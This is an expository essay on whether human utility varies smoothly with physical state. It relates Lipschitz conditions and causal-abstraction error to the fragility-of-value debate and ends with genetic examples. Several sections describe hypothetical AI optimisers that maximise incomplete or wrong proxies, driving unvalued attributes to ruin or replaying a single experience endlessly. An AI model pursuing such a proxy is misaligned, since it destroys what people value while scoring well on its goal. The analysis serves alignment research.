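# Whether human values vary smoothly with the physical state of the world, and what follows for the fragility of value and for abstraction-error bounds

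## Utility, distance and smoothness: what the question means

Utility, in decision theory, is a number that measures how good an outcome is by some set of values. A physical state is a full description of a system at one time. Human utility varies smoothly with the physical state of the world if states that differ only slightly in their physics must also differ only slightly in value. Whether it does matters whenever people act on a simplified picture of the world, because a slightly inaccurate picture does little harm if similar states have similar value, but may do a great deal of harm if they do not.

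An empty house in winter shows both possibilities. If the owner lets it cool by one degree, from ten degrees Celsius to nine, her heating bill falls slightly and nothing else changes. If she lets it cool by the same amount from one degree to zero, she again saves a little on heating, but the water in the pipes freezes, the pipes burst, and the leak ruins the floors and ceilings.

### States, utilities and distances

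At the finest level, the state of the house includes the position and motion of every particle in it. A history is a sequence of such states, for instance the states of the house from November to March. A utility function, written u, assigns a number to each state or each history.

These numbers have to represent the size of differences, which a ranking doesn't do. A ranking that puts burst pipes below a dry house is the same whether the gap between them is a hundredth of a unit or a million units. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the usual solution in 1944, deriving utilities from a person's preferences among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the resulting scale is unique up to positive linear transformation. Only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

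A metric, d, is a rule that gives the distance between any two states. It must be symmetric, give zero only when the two states are identical, and never make the direct distance greater than the distance by way of a third state (the triangle inequality). A pseudometric meets the same conditions, except that it may give zero for different states. The difference between two thermometer readings is a pseudometric rather than a metric on states of the house, because two arrangements of the furniture at the same temperature are at distance zero.

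A utility function is Lipschitz, after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, if there is some finite number K such that, for every pair of states x and y,

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ K·d(x,y).

The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) define it as the supremum, over all pairs of points, of the difference in output divided by the distance in input. "Smooth" is shorthand here for "Lipschitz with a K that is not too large", so a smooth function can have kinks but not jumps. This definition keeps u fixed and varies the state, whereas the fragility-of-value thesis is about varying the goal. According to that thesis, a future steered by goals that lack even one component of human values may lose almost all its worth.

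### The heated house in numbers

Suppose the owner heats the house to T °C, where T can lie anywhere from −20 to 30. Heating costs 2 units of utility per degree, and burst pipes cost 100 units if T is 0 or below. Then

u(T) = −2T, minus a further 100 when T ≤ 0.

The scale's zero is the cost of keeping the house at freezing point, so temperatures below freezing bring a small saving as well as burst pipes.

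| Two temperatures (°C) | Distance | Difference in utility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 and −4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 98 | 98 |
| 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 998 |
| 0.001 and 0 | 0.001 | 99.998 | 99,998 |

On either side of zero the ratio is always 2, so K = 2 there. No finite K works across zero, because the ratio between a small temperature δ above freezing and 0 is 100/δ − 2, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. A boundary like this, where utility jumps by a large amount over a very small distance, is a cliff. The formula also has no best temperature, because for any setting above zero, a slightly cooler one is better. An owner who maximises u therefore chooses the lowest setting above zero that her thermostat allows.

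For practical purposes, the size of K matters as much as whether it is finite. Real pipes do not all burst at exactly 0 °C, so the cliff is probably a steep ramp. If the damage rises evenly from nothing at 0.1 °C to the full 100 units at 0 °C, utility is Lipschitz, with K = 998. A guarantee that multiplies every temperature error by 998 is of little use to somebody with an ordinary thermometer.

### Smooth by which distance?

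The Lipschitz constant K depends on both the utility function and the metric. Some of this dependence is trivial. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius reduces the house's K from 2 to about 1.1, and doubling all utilities doubles it. But changing the metric can also have a nontrivial effect, such as making a function with a cliff Lipschitz.

Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the point with a toy problem of five states, holding the states' values fixed while changing the distance between states. The identity metric, at one extreme, puts any two different states at distance 1, so every function is continuous and every bounded function is Lipschitz. A pseudometric at the other extreme puts all states at distance zero, so only constant functions are continuous. The value function is also continuous under an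 intermediate distance based on the states' long-run behavior.

With the identity metric, the heated house has K = 100, the full range of its utilities. This is finite but no use to the owner, because the metric puts every temperature as far from its neighbour as from any other. A more sensible repair keeps the difference in degrees and adds 50 whenever two temperatures lie on opposite sides of freezing, which gives K = 2 everywhere. The extreme version of this repair uses the difference in utility as the distance, which gives K = 1 for any utility function.

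The answer to "is there some distance under which human utility is Lipschitz?" is therefore trivially yes. The harder question is whether anyone can specify such a distance, and preferably compute it, without already knowing the utilities. Mathematics does not determine which distance to use. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) leaves the distance function open because it depends on the application. It gives the example of a data set that includes gender and height, where a researcher with no interest in gender can give it zero weight, and her colleague can do the same with height.

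### Two weaker conditions

Utility might fail to be Lipschitz and still come close, in either of two ways. One version allows a fixed slack ε:

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ K·d(x,y) + ε.

Geometers call functions that satisfy this condition coarse-Lipschitz (Baudier and Lancien, 2025, *Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions*). *Metric geometry of locally compact groups* (2014) notes that such functions need not be continuous, so the slack allows jumps. For maps between Banach spaces, of which the real line is the simplest, *Some properties of coarse Lipschitz maps between Banach spaces* (2016) gives an equivalent condition: the ordinary Lipschitz inequality holds for all pairs of points at least some fixed distance apart. The slack therefore removes any limit on how steeply a function can change over shorter distances, which is where cliffs occur.

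How much this weakens the condition depends on ε. The heated house satisfies the relaxed condition with K = 2 and ε = 100, and no smaller ε works with any K. But 100 is the entire range of the house's utilities, so the inequality would hold even with K = 0 and rules out nothing. *Estimating the Average of a Lipschitz-Continuous Function from One Sample* (2011) gives a way to replace a function that obeys a relaxed condition of this kind with a truly Lipschitz one, changing no value by more than ε/2. For the house, the straight line −2T − 50 is one such replacement, with K = 2 and an error of 50 at every temperature.

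The other version requires a true Lipschitz bound everywhere outside an exceptional set of states. If we exclude all temperatures strictly within half a degree of freezing, any two remaining temperatures on opposite sides of zero are at least one degree apart, so K = 98. If we exclude a band only a tenth of a degree wide, K rises to 998. Shrinking the exceptional set here makes K larger, and calling the set "small" requires a measure of its size, such as the probability that the world ends up in it.

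### Utility of a moment, of a history, and of what is to come

Discussions of whether value is smooth often run together three functions that can behave quite differently.

The utility of a momentary state measures how good things are at that moment. When a pipe splits, the ice still plugs it and the floors are dry, so by this measure the house at −1 °C is hardly worse than the house at 1 °C. The utility of a history covers the whole winter, including the thaw and the flood. The 100-unit loss is in the utility of the history, and the formula for u(T) summarizes such histories by the temperature at which the owner keeps the house.

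A third quantity is expected future utility given the present state. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and reward, this is called the value function. Le Lan and colleagues define it as the expected sum of rewards from the present state onward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

Smooth rewards do not guarantee a smooth value function, because small differences can grow. If one step of the dynamics can double the distance between two states, ten steps can multiply it by 1,024; this follows from the rule, which Asadi and colleagues state as a lemma, that Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into another. Suppose that rewards have Lipschitz constant K_R and that each step stretches distances by a factor of at most L. For a process that runs on without further choices, the constant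 of the value function is then at most

K_R·(1 + γL + (γL)² + …) = K_R / (1 − γL), provided that γL < 1.

If K_R = 2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 20 when L = 1 and 200 when L = 1.1. When L = 1.2, the sum diverges and there is no bound. Le Lan and colleagues need the same condition, γL < 1, for their theorem that Lipschitz rewards and dynamics make the best achievable value Lipschitz. For an agent that follows a fixed rule, the rule must also be continuous. They prove that a deterministic rule for choosing among separate actions can be continuous over a connected space of states only if it always chooses the same action. For example, a thermostat that switches a boiler on at 5 °C follows a discontinuous rule.

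Taking an expectation can also do the opposite and smooth a cliff away. Suppose the owner chooses a setting S, and the actual temperature is uniformly distributed within one degree of S. As S goes from −1 to 1, the probability of burst pipes falls linearly from 1 to 0, and expected utility rises by 48 units per degree. Expected utility is therefore Lipschitz in the setting, with K = 48, although utility still has a cliff in the actual temperature.

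### Continuity in probabilities is a different matter

Expected utility theory has an axiom called Continuity, one of the four behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns gambles. If A is no better than B and B is no better than C, there must be some probability p at which a person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom ensures that evaluations of gambles respond properly to the probabilities of their prizes. It places no condition on how physically similar the prizes are, so a person can accept the theory without accepting that value varies smoothly with the physical state of the world.

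The owner of the heated house satisfies the axiom despite the cliff in her utility. Let A be 0 °C with burst pipes (utility −100), B a safe 10 °C (−20), and C a cheaper 1 °C (−2). She is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise when −100p − 2(1 − p) = −20, so p is about 0.18. Her preferences change gradually with p but jump as T crosses zero.

Hosoya (2023) makes this separation precise in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*. The original theorem holds without any notion of closeness among outcomes. A utility function that is continuous in outcomes requires a further condition, roughly that a preference which holds all along a converging sequence of gambles also holds, at least weakly, in the limit. The house violates this condition because settings of 1, 0.1, 0.01 °C and so on are all better than 10 °C, while their limit, 0 °C,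 is far worse. Even continuity does not guarantee a finite K. Hosoya mentions √x as a utility function that economists would naturally want to use for quantities from zero upward. It is continuous, but the change in utility between 0 and x, divided by the distance x, is 1/√x, which grows without bound as x approaches zero.

Stefánsson points out in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that a person can also have continuous values over sure outcomes and still violate the continuity axiom over gambles. For example, she may care about something that varies continuously, such as lifetime income, but refuse every gamble that carries any chance of destitution. But suppose she accepts the axiom for outcomes that are next to each other in her ranking, and will always accept a slightly worse bad outcome in exchange for a slightly better chance of avoiding it. Stefánsson shows that a chain of small steps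 then leads her to accept a gamble on the very worst outcome.

### Coarse descriptions and causal models

The owner of a house thinks about it in terms of T, a coarse description that stands for an enormous number of detailed states of its particles. The abstraction map, τ, sends each detailed state to its coarse description, and a cell is the set of all detailed states with the same coarse description. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can air either or both of two advertisements. The detailed state lists every vote. The coarse state records only the winner and the totals for three groups of 33 voters, so a cell contains all the ways of voting that produce the same totals.

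To choose well, the owner also needs to know what her actions will do. A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each variable the model explains, an equation that fixes its value given the others. Background variables, such as the weather, get their values from outside the model. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Some detailed interventions have no coarse counterpart. In the voting example, it is unclear what change in the group totals would correspond to forcing the third voter to vote yes, so Beckers and Halpern allow interventions only on the advertisements.

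A coarse model is rarely exact. Beckers and colleagues measure its error by computing the result of the same intervention in two ways. First, they run the detailed system and apply τ to the result. Second, they translate the intervention into coarse terms and take the coarse model's prediction. The abstraction error, α, is the worst-case distance between the two answers. If the owner's model of her heating is off by half a degree at worst, α is 0.5.

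When predictions are probability distributions, one suitable distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, a forecast that gives equal chances to 1 and 3 degrees is 0.2 degrees from one that gives equal chances to 1.2 and 3.2 degrees. Total variation, a common alternative, assigns these two forecasts the maximum distance because they have no temperature in common. The owner ultimately cares about regret, the utility she loses by choosing the action her model recommends instead of the best available one, and K converts an error in degrees into a bound on that loss.

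Even a model with α = 0 can leave her exposed to a large loss of utility. Beckers and colleagues point out that one could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Similarly, a house with a mean temperature of 5 °C may be at 5 °C throughout or have a warm living room and a frozen kitchen pipe. Both states lie in the same cell, at distance zero by the thermometer, but their utilities differ by about 100 units. The formula for u(T) assumes even heating. Beckers and colleagues address the problem by assigning probabilities to the different detailed ways of carrying out a coarse intervention. If the heater has a fan that circulates the air, for example, fairly even warmth is by far the most likely result.

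## What the fragility argument varies: a goal, not a state

The argument that human value is fragile concerns slight changes to a goal, although the thesis sounds like a claim that value drops sharply when the world changes slightly. The argument comes from *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

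Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morals and what he calls metamorals, both in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. He would welcome an unfamiliar future, such as a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures, but he thinks such a future will come about only if whatever steers it wants something of that kind.

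### Removing one value at a time

Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all of human values, takes one away, and asks what that mind would do with the universe. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that did not care whether its feelings were about anything real could spend its existence feeling that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. In his last case, the mind places no value on subjective experience, and it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He says he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

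Yudkowsky thinks that several such omissions would each be fatal, but not that every omission would be. In the essay, he mostly states and illustrates this conclusion. He writes that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias.

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) gives a better-known image. Dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's telephone number correctly does not reach a person who is 90% similar to him, and a goal system that is 90% right need not deliver 90% of the value. The same page has a subtler version of the boredom case. An alien species shares nearly all human values but has a lower setting for boredom, so it devotes most of its computing power to replaying one peak experience with the pixels in slightly different colours. The aliens still value novelty, but they count each replay as a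 new experience, whereas humans would count it as the same one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), quotes Yudkowsky's more general claim that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value that an AI produced from it would fall off rapidly. Counting wrong digits or mutated bytes measures how far apart two descriptions of a goal are, not how far apart two states of the world are.

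MIRI did not regard every small difference in goals as dangerous. It proposed that an AI should work out what people would want on reflection, instead of following a list of good ideas from its programmers. If two projects both managed this, and one had researchers who were 20% kinder, MIRI would expect the results to be about equally good.

### Would boredom arise anyway?

One reply to the boredom example is that a capable agent will acquire boredom without anyone building it in. An agent that keeps doing the same thing will miss better ways of achieving its goals. It has to explore to do science or build spaceships, and evolution presumably gave humans boredom for much the same reason.

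Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in the essay and answers that efficient exploration requires far less novelty than people want. A typical goal-directed agent would explore only as much as was useful, then exploit the best option it had found, over and over. For example, an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would at first put a lot of effort into finding better methods. As the improvements became smaller, it would search less and make more paperclips, always by the best known method.

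A small calculation shows how little novelty this can involve. Suppose an agent has 1,000 days, and each day it can try a new activity or repeat an old one. New activities are worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and an activity is worth the same each time. The agent does best if it tries new activities until it finds one worth at least about 0.97, then repeats that one until the end. The search takes about 33 days on average. With a million days, it would take about 1,000, so the share of days spent on something new falls from about 3% to 0.1%.

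The reply would be stronger in a world where the value of activities kept changing, because the agent would have to keep checking its alternatives. But the agent would still stop once further checks were not worth the effort. Humans want new experiences for their own sake, even when they have nothing left to learn about which experience is best, and an agent that explores only when it is useful lacks that desire.

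### How much can a slightly wrong goal cost?

In all these examples, the true utility function, u, stays fixed while the goal being optimised changes. That goal is a second function, v, often called a proxy. An optimiser finds the reachable state with the highest v, and the loss from the error is the highest reachable u minus the u of that state.

The Lipschitz condition limits how much u can differ between nearby states, but the best state by u and the best state by v can be as far apart as any two possible states. If they were within distance r of each other, a Lipschitz constant K would limit the loss in u to K·r, but the fragility argument doesn't require them to be close.

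There is nevertheless a simple guarantee. Suppose that v is within ε of u on every reachable state. Let x be the best state by u and y the state that the optimiser chooses, which is the best by v. Then

u(y) ≥ v(y) − ε ≥ v(x) − ε ≥ u(x) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because u and v are close, and the middle step holds because y maximises v. So the optimiser loses at most 2ε, however hard it optimises. It can lose the full 2ε. For example, if two states are worth 10 and 8 and the proxy rates both at 9, it errs by 1 on each, and the optimiser may choose the worse state and lose 2.

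When rewards arrive over time, the bound is 2ε per step, as the alignment researcher Alex Turner has pointed out in the debate over fragility. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of at most 0.1 in each reward, the total discounted loss is at most 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.

The proof holds even if the utility function u has many abrupt jumps, because it uses no distance between states and doesn't assume that u is continuous. It does require closeness on every reachable state, including states that nobody has seen or thought of.

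### Why deleting a value is a large change

Yudkowsky's minds fail that requirement. Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 hours to fill, and each hour has a quality between 0 and 1. Its true utility counts an experience only the first time. The proxy lacks boredom, so it counts every hour in full. A varied programme of average quality 0.9 scores 900 on both measures, and comparing them on ordinary varied lives would show no difference. But a programme that repeats one perfect hour 1,000 times scores 1,000 on the proxy and 1 on true utility.

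The error on that programme is 999, so the 2ε guarantee permits a loss of almost 2,000 and is useless. The actual loss is at least 899 out of 900. The proxy is not close to u in the sense the bound requires, even if it is missing only a single clause and is right about every life anyone has lived.

Carlsmith describes a general argument of this form, called extremal Goodhart. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.) True utility and a slightly wrong proxy for it may be well correlated within a limited range of options. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger range, where the correlation may break down and the state that scores highest on the proxy may be no better than a random one. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

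One way to represent the thesis is to treat the value of the future as a product of many factors, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). Few futures then get most of the achievable value, even among those that score well on average. With ten factors, each between 0 and 1, a future with nine perfect scores and one zero averages 0.9 but is worth nothing, and a future that scores 0.9 on all ten is worth only about 0.35.

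This product has no sudden drops. If the distance between two futures is the sum of the differences in their ten scores, the product's Lipschitz constant is 1. The worthless future that lacks only one factor is a full unit away from the perfect one, and value declines steadily between them.

### Ruin from a continuous utility function

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result of this kind for a class of utility functions. A state in their model consists of L attributes that a person cares about. True utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, forces trade-offs. Each attribute has a minimum value.

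The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, so it correctly gives a higher score to more of any of them. The robot then moves the world step by step through feasible states, and the proxy approaches its highest attainable value, or grows without limit if there is no such value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and get a higher proxy score, so the process would not have settled.

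An omitted attribute at its floor is not necessarily a disaster, and the second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. The theorem assumes that, for every u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded) when the floors are ignored. Then, for any incomplete proxy of the kind described and any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility down to that level or below, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if any of these sets is not compact, the guarantee fails for some proxies and paths.

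For example, suppose there are two attributes, income and health. Both start at 0, and gaining a unit of one means losing a unit of the other, so their sum cannot exceed 0. Each unit above 0 adds 1 to utility, and each unit below 0 subtracts 3. The starting point is the best available state, with utility 0. A robot that maximizes only income raises it until health reaches its floor. If that floor is −1,000, income ends at 1,000 and utility at 1,000 − 3,000 = −2,000. If the floor is −1,000,000, utility ends at −2,000,000.

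Utility in this example is Lipschitz everywhere, with K = 3 if distance is the total change in the two attributes. The harm comes from a long series of exchanges, each of which lowers utility a little, and it also depends on the terms of exchange. If a unit below 0 subtracted only 1, the robot's trades would cancel out and utility would stay at 0 forever. In that case the set of feasible states with utility of at least 0 is unbounded, so the compactness condition fails.

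Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. The best state has each at 5, for a total of 20. If the system starts with revenue and quality at 3 and the other two at 6.4, a total of 18.8, and its proxy includes only revenue and quality, then shifting resources towards those two first raises the total to 20 and then lowers it to 14.1 by the time diversity and well-being reach 0. Utility also rises and then falls in their own simulation.

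Losing six out of twenty is hardly ruin, which shows how much the theorem depends on a low floor. Whether the things people value have low floors is an empirical question. A collection of songs can't become less diverse than one song, but it is much less clear how badly a society can go wrong.

The paper also shows two ways to prevent the harm. If the robot leaves all omitted attributes as they are, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a true gain. The person can also keep replacing the proxy, each time with the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. If the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough, this steadily improves the outcome until the most important attributes matter equally. If the robot may destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the person gets the best guaranteed outcome by switching it off at once.

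### Cliffs without fragility

So value can be fragile without a cliff in the utility function, and a utility function with a cliff can tolerate errors in the goal quite well. In the heated house, utility drops by 100 when the temperature reaches freezing. Suppose the owner programs her thermostat with a goal that accounts for the burst pipes but penalizes heating by 2.2 units per degree, when the true penalty is 2. The goal is off by as much as 6 units at 30 °C, but it still selects the lowest setting above freezing, as the true utility does, so she loses nothing.

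If her goal instead placed the freezing point at −1 °C, the thermostat would settle just above that, and she would save about 2 units on heating but lose 100 to the flood. This one-degree error makes her goal wrong by the full 100 units between −1 and 0 °C. Cliffs matter to the fragility argument because a small mistake about where a cliff lies is a large mistake about the utility of the states nearby. Whether that makes value fragile also depends on which mistakes are likely and which states the optimiser will reach.

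### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, questioned the thesis in her 2019 essay *But exactly how complex and fragile?* She was not convinced that any gap at all between a description of value and true value would lose everything. She observed that the usual examples leave out something like boredom or consciousness entirely, which is like specifying a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that had learned from many faces would also make errors, but most of its faces would look like faces. She guessed that learned values would likewise be much closer to human values than hand-written ones.

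The examples also assume that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its initial values forever. Grace pointed out that the world already has many agents, such as corporations, whose goals differ somewhat from general human values, and many forces, such as law and social pressure, that correct them. If AI gained influence gradually, the outcome would depend on how fast people could correct its goals compared with how fast its influence grew. She considered this an empirical question and had seen little analysis of it.

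Her comparison with faces is good evidence about typical outputs, but weaker evidence about optimised ones. A system that generates realistic faces draws them from the range it has learned, whereas an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest. When researchers have searched without other constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier, they have tended to get noise and strange patterns. Since the bound of 2ε depends on the worst reachable state, a proxy that is right about nearly all faces could still fail to meet it.

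### Distance or dynamics?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Grace that "any distance" has no fixed meaning, because two outcomes may be close in human concepts but far apart in an AI's representation of the world, or the reverse. He argued that value might well be robust when distance is measured in human concepts, but that it is certainly fragile under many mathematically simple measures, and that nobody knows how to write down the measure people use. Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, thought machine learning might supply a good measure. The two did not resolve that disagreement.

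Turner thought that both Grace and her critics had left something out. In his view, fragility measures how much a particular kind of change at the start affects the desirability of the final outcome, given a starting point and some dynamics. Two people could agree on how far a flawed goal is from the true one and still disagree about the result, because one expects a single all-powerful maximiser and the other expects a slow transition with many partly reliable systems.

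The 1,000-hour civilisation shows how much the dynamics can matter. Suppose it has 10,000 possible programmes. The endless repetition has the highest proxy score, and all the others are varied and have a true utility of about 900. A maximiser picks the repetition. A quantiliser, a proposed kind of milder optimiser, picks at random from some top fraction of the options. With the same error in its goal and a fraction of 1%, it chooses among 100 programmes and picks the repetition one time in a hundred, so its average true utility is about 891.

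Wentworth defended his approach as practical. If researchers had to specify a whole scenario before asking whether values are fragile, they would have to start again for every scenario. His approach lets them answer the question once for each measure of distance, then choose the measure that suits a given scenario. The right measure might depend on which things the AI treats as similar, in the case of a single powerful AI, or on which outcomes are equally profitable, in an economy of competing AI companies.

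The two came closer to agreeing when they wrote the problem out. An action leads to a state of the world, and utility depends on the state. One can therefore set the action aside and ask which changes to the utility function give a new function whose best reachable states are still nearly as good by the original. The dynamics constrain which states are reachable. Turner agreed that this was basically what he had in mind, though he wasn't sure there were good theorems to find.

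### Fragility as curvature

Wentworth added a toy model to show what an answer might look like. Near a smooth maximum, utility falls approximately quadratically, and the matrix of its second derivatives, called the Hessian, determines how steeply it falls in each direction. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction, and its eigenvalue gives the curvature in that direction. People hardly mind a change in a direction whose eigenvalue is near 0, but they care a great deal about a change in one whose eigenvalue is far below 0.

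Someone with diabetes who balances carbohydrates against insulin makes a convenient illustration. Let a be the carbohydrates and b the insulin in excess of the ideal amounts, in units chosen so that one unit of each cancels the other. Suppose that

u(a, b) = 100 − 25.25a² − 25.25b² + 49.5ab.

The second derivative is −50.5 in each variable and the mixed second derivative is 49.5, so the eigenvalues are −1 in the direction where both variables rise equally and −100 in the direction where one rises as much as the other falls. Utility is 99 with one unit too much of both carbohydrate and insulin, but 0 with one unit too much carbohydrate and one unit too little insulin, although the two states are equally far from the ideal.

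Suppose an optimiser has a proxy with the same shape as true utility but its peak in the wrong place, at a = 2 and b = 0. If the optimiser can choose any state, it goes to that peak, where true utility is 100 − 25.25 × 4 = −1, a loss of 101. If a pump automatically matches insulin to carbohydrates, the optimiser can reach only states with a = b. Among those, the proxy is highest at a = b = 1, where true utility is 99. The same mistake now reduces true utility by 1 instead of 101, because the constraint blocks movement in the direction in which true utility falls fastest.

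This utility function is smooth, so its fragility again doesn't come from jumps. The model has limits, and Wentworth himself said it had a long list of problems. It describes only the neighbourhood of a maximum, and an optimiser without boredom doesn't stay there. It can't handle a function like the heated house's, which has a jump beside its best values and no maximum. The eigenvalues also depend on the units used to measure each variable, which again raises Wentworth's question about which distance to use.

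### Whose values, and how hard does anyone optimise?

"Value is fragile" can stand for several claims, which Carlsmith separates in a further essay. He defines value fragility as the claim that, for any two agents with slightly different values, a future optimised intensely for the values one of them would hold after reflection will by default be worth little to the other. A separate claim is that agents with slightly different psychologies would end up with different values after reflection. Carlsmith's best guess is that this is false for small variations on a single person. Two further questions are whether real agents will optimise so intensely and whether a world with many powerful agents would be as bad as a world with one.

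He also gives cases in which fragility fails. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be entirely content with what an agent that wants as many as possible does, though the reverse isn't true. People who mainly want to prevent suffering may not mind a universe full of paperclips. And if one agent cares even a little about the other's values, and the other is fairly easy to satisfy, both may do well.

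If the argument from extreme optimisation is sound, it also applies to differences between people, since, as Carlsmith points out, nothing in it restricts it to machines. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of repeated bliss or of pleasant experiences without real referents, and on Yudkowsky's account those futures have lost nearly all their value. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might also find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless. Either most people's ideal futures are almost worthless to most other people, or some differences in values are harmless even under heavy optimisation. If some differences are harmless, it would help to know which, because some AI systems might differ from people only in similar ways.

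*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) makes parts of the argument more exact. It measures the misspecification of human values by a number β, which is 0 when there is none. One theorem suggests that no test for closeness to human values can exclude every catastrophic value function if it allows any nontrivial β. A second, more hopeful theorem is that humans can tolerate more misspecification the more states they regard as perfect. The first result does not conflict with the bound of 2ε. A goal within a small β of human values on every state could not be catastrophic, so β must measure a weaker kind of closeness.

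Even if good futures are a narrow target, they need not be unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, compares them to flying machines. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. The comparison is fair up to a point, but engineers could crash many prototypes and try again, whereas Yudkowsky worries about an optimiser that would leave nobody able to correct the design.

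## From one changed DNA letter to a changed life

If human values stay fixed and only the physical state varies, genetics provides some of the clearest apparent cliffs in value, because changing one letter of DNA can shorten a life by decades.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA, then splices the RNA, cutting out the stretches it does not need and joining the rest. It then reads the result three letters at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, stands for one amino acid, and the chain of amino acids folds into the protein.

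### Progeria

Children with Hutchinson–Gilford progeria syndrome lose their hair and the fat under their skin, and they develop stiff joints and artery disease like that of much older people. About one person in 18 million has the syndrome, according to *Single-cell analysis of the progeria arterial wall* (2026), and over 90% of cases come from the same change, a C replaced by a T at position 1,824 of the LMNA gene. The parents are healthy because the change is new in the child.

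This change turns the codon GGC into GGT, which still codes for the amino acid glycine. But it also makes the surrounding sequence work better as a splicing signal, so the cell often cuts the RNA in the wrong place. The RNA then lacks 150 letters and the protein lacks 50 amino acids, as *The Accumulation of Progerin Underlies the Loss of Aortic Smooth Muscle Cells* (2024) explains.

The cell normally attaches a fatty chemical group to one end of the protein and later cuts that end off. The finished protein, lamin A, joins the mesh that supports the cell's nucleus from inside. The missing piece contains the site for the cut, so the shortened protein, progerin, keeps the fatty group and clings to the edge of the nucleus. According to *Genetic Determinants of Wound Healing* (2026), this causes the nucleus to bulge, DNA damage to build up, and the cell to age early. Muscle cells in the walls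 of the large arteries die, and the arteries stiffen and narrow. The children die at an average age of about 14.6 years, usually from a heart attack or a stroke.

### Sickle-cell disease

Sickle-cell disease is far more common, with around 300,000 new cases a year worldwide according to *Efficacy of Automated Red Cell Exchange for Sickle Cell Disease* (2026). It affects haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. In 1949, Linus Pauling's team found that haemoglobin from patients moves differently in an electric field, and in 1956 Vernon Ingram traced the difference to a single mutation. *Sickle Cell Anemia and Inflammation* (2025) describes the mutation as a change from A to T in the gene HBB, which turns the codon GAG into GTG. This replaces glutamic acid with valine as the sixth amino acid of haemoglobin's beta chain.

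Glutamic acid is electrically charged, whereas valine repels water. The difference hardly matters while the haemoglobin carries oxygen. But when the molecule releases the oxygen, it changes shape and exposes the valine, which fits into a pocket on a neighbouring molecule. The molecules join into long fibres that bend the cell into a stiff sickle. Stiff cells block small blood vessels, which causes severe pain and, over time, kills tissue.

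The steepest step in this chain happens in the blood, long after the change in the DNA. *Oxygen Timing as Therapy* (2026) notes that small increases in the concentration of oxygen-free sickle haemoglobin make fibres form exponentially faster. The rate changes continuously, but a slightly lower oxygen level can make the difference between an ordinary day and a medical emergency.

### How small is one letter?

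Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, sequenced the DNA of a family of 28 people. Part of their analysis covered 2.66 billion letters, or 91.9% of the chromosomes other than X and Y. One full set of those chromosomes therefore has about 2.9 billion letters, and a person's two sets have about 5.8 billion. Progeria results from one changed letter, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that total. The most severe form of sickle-cell disease results from two, one in each copy of HBB.

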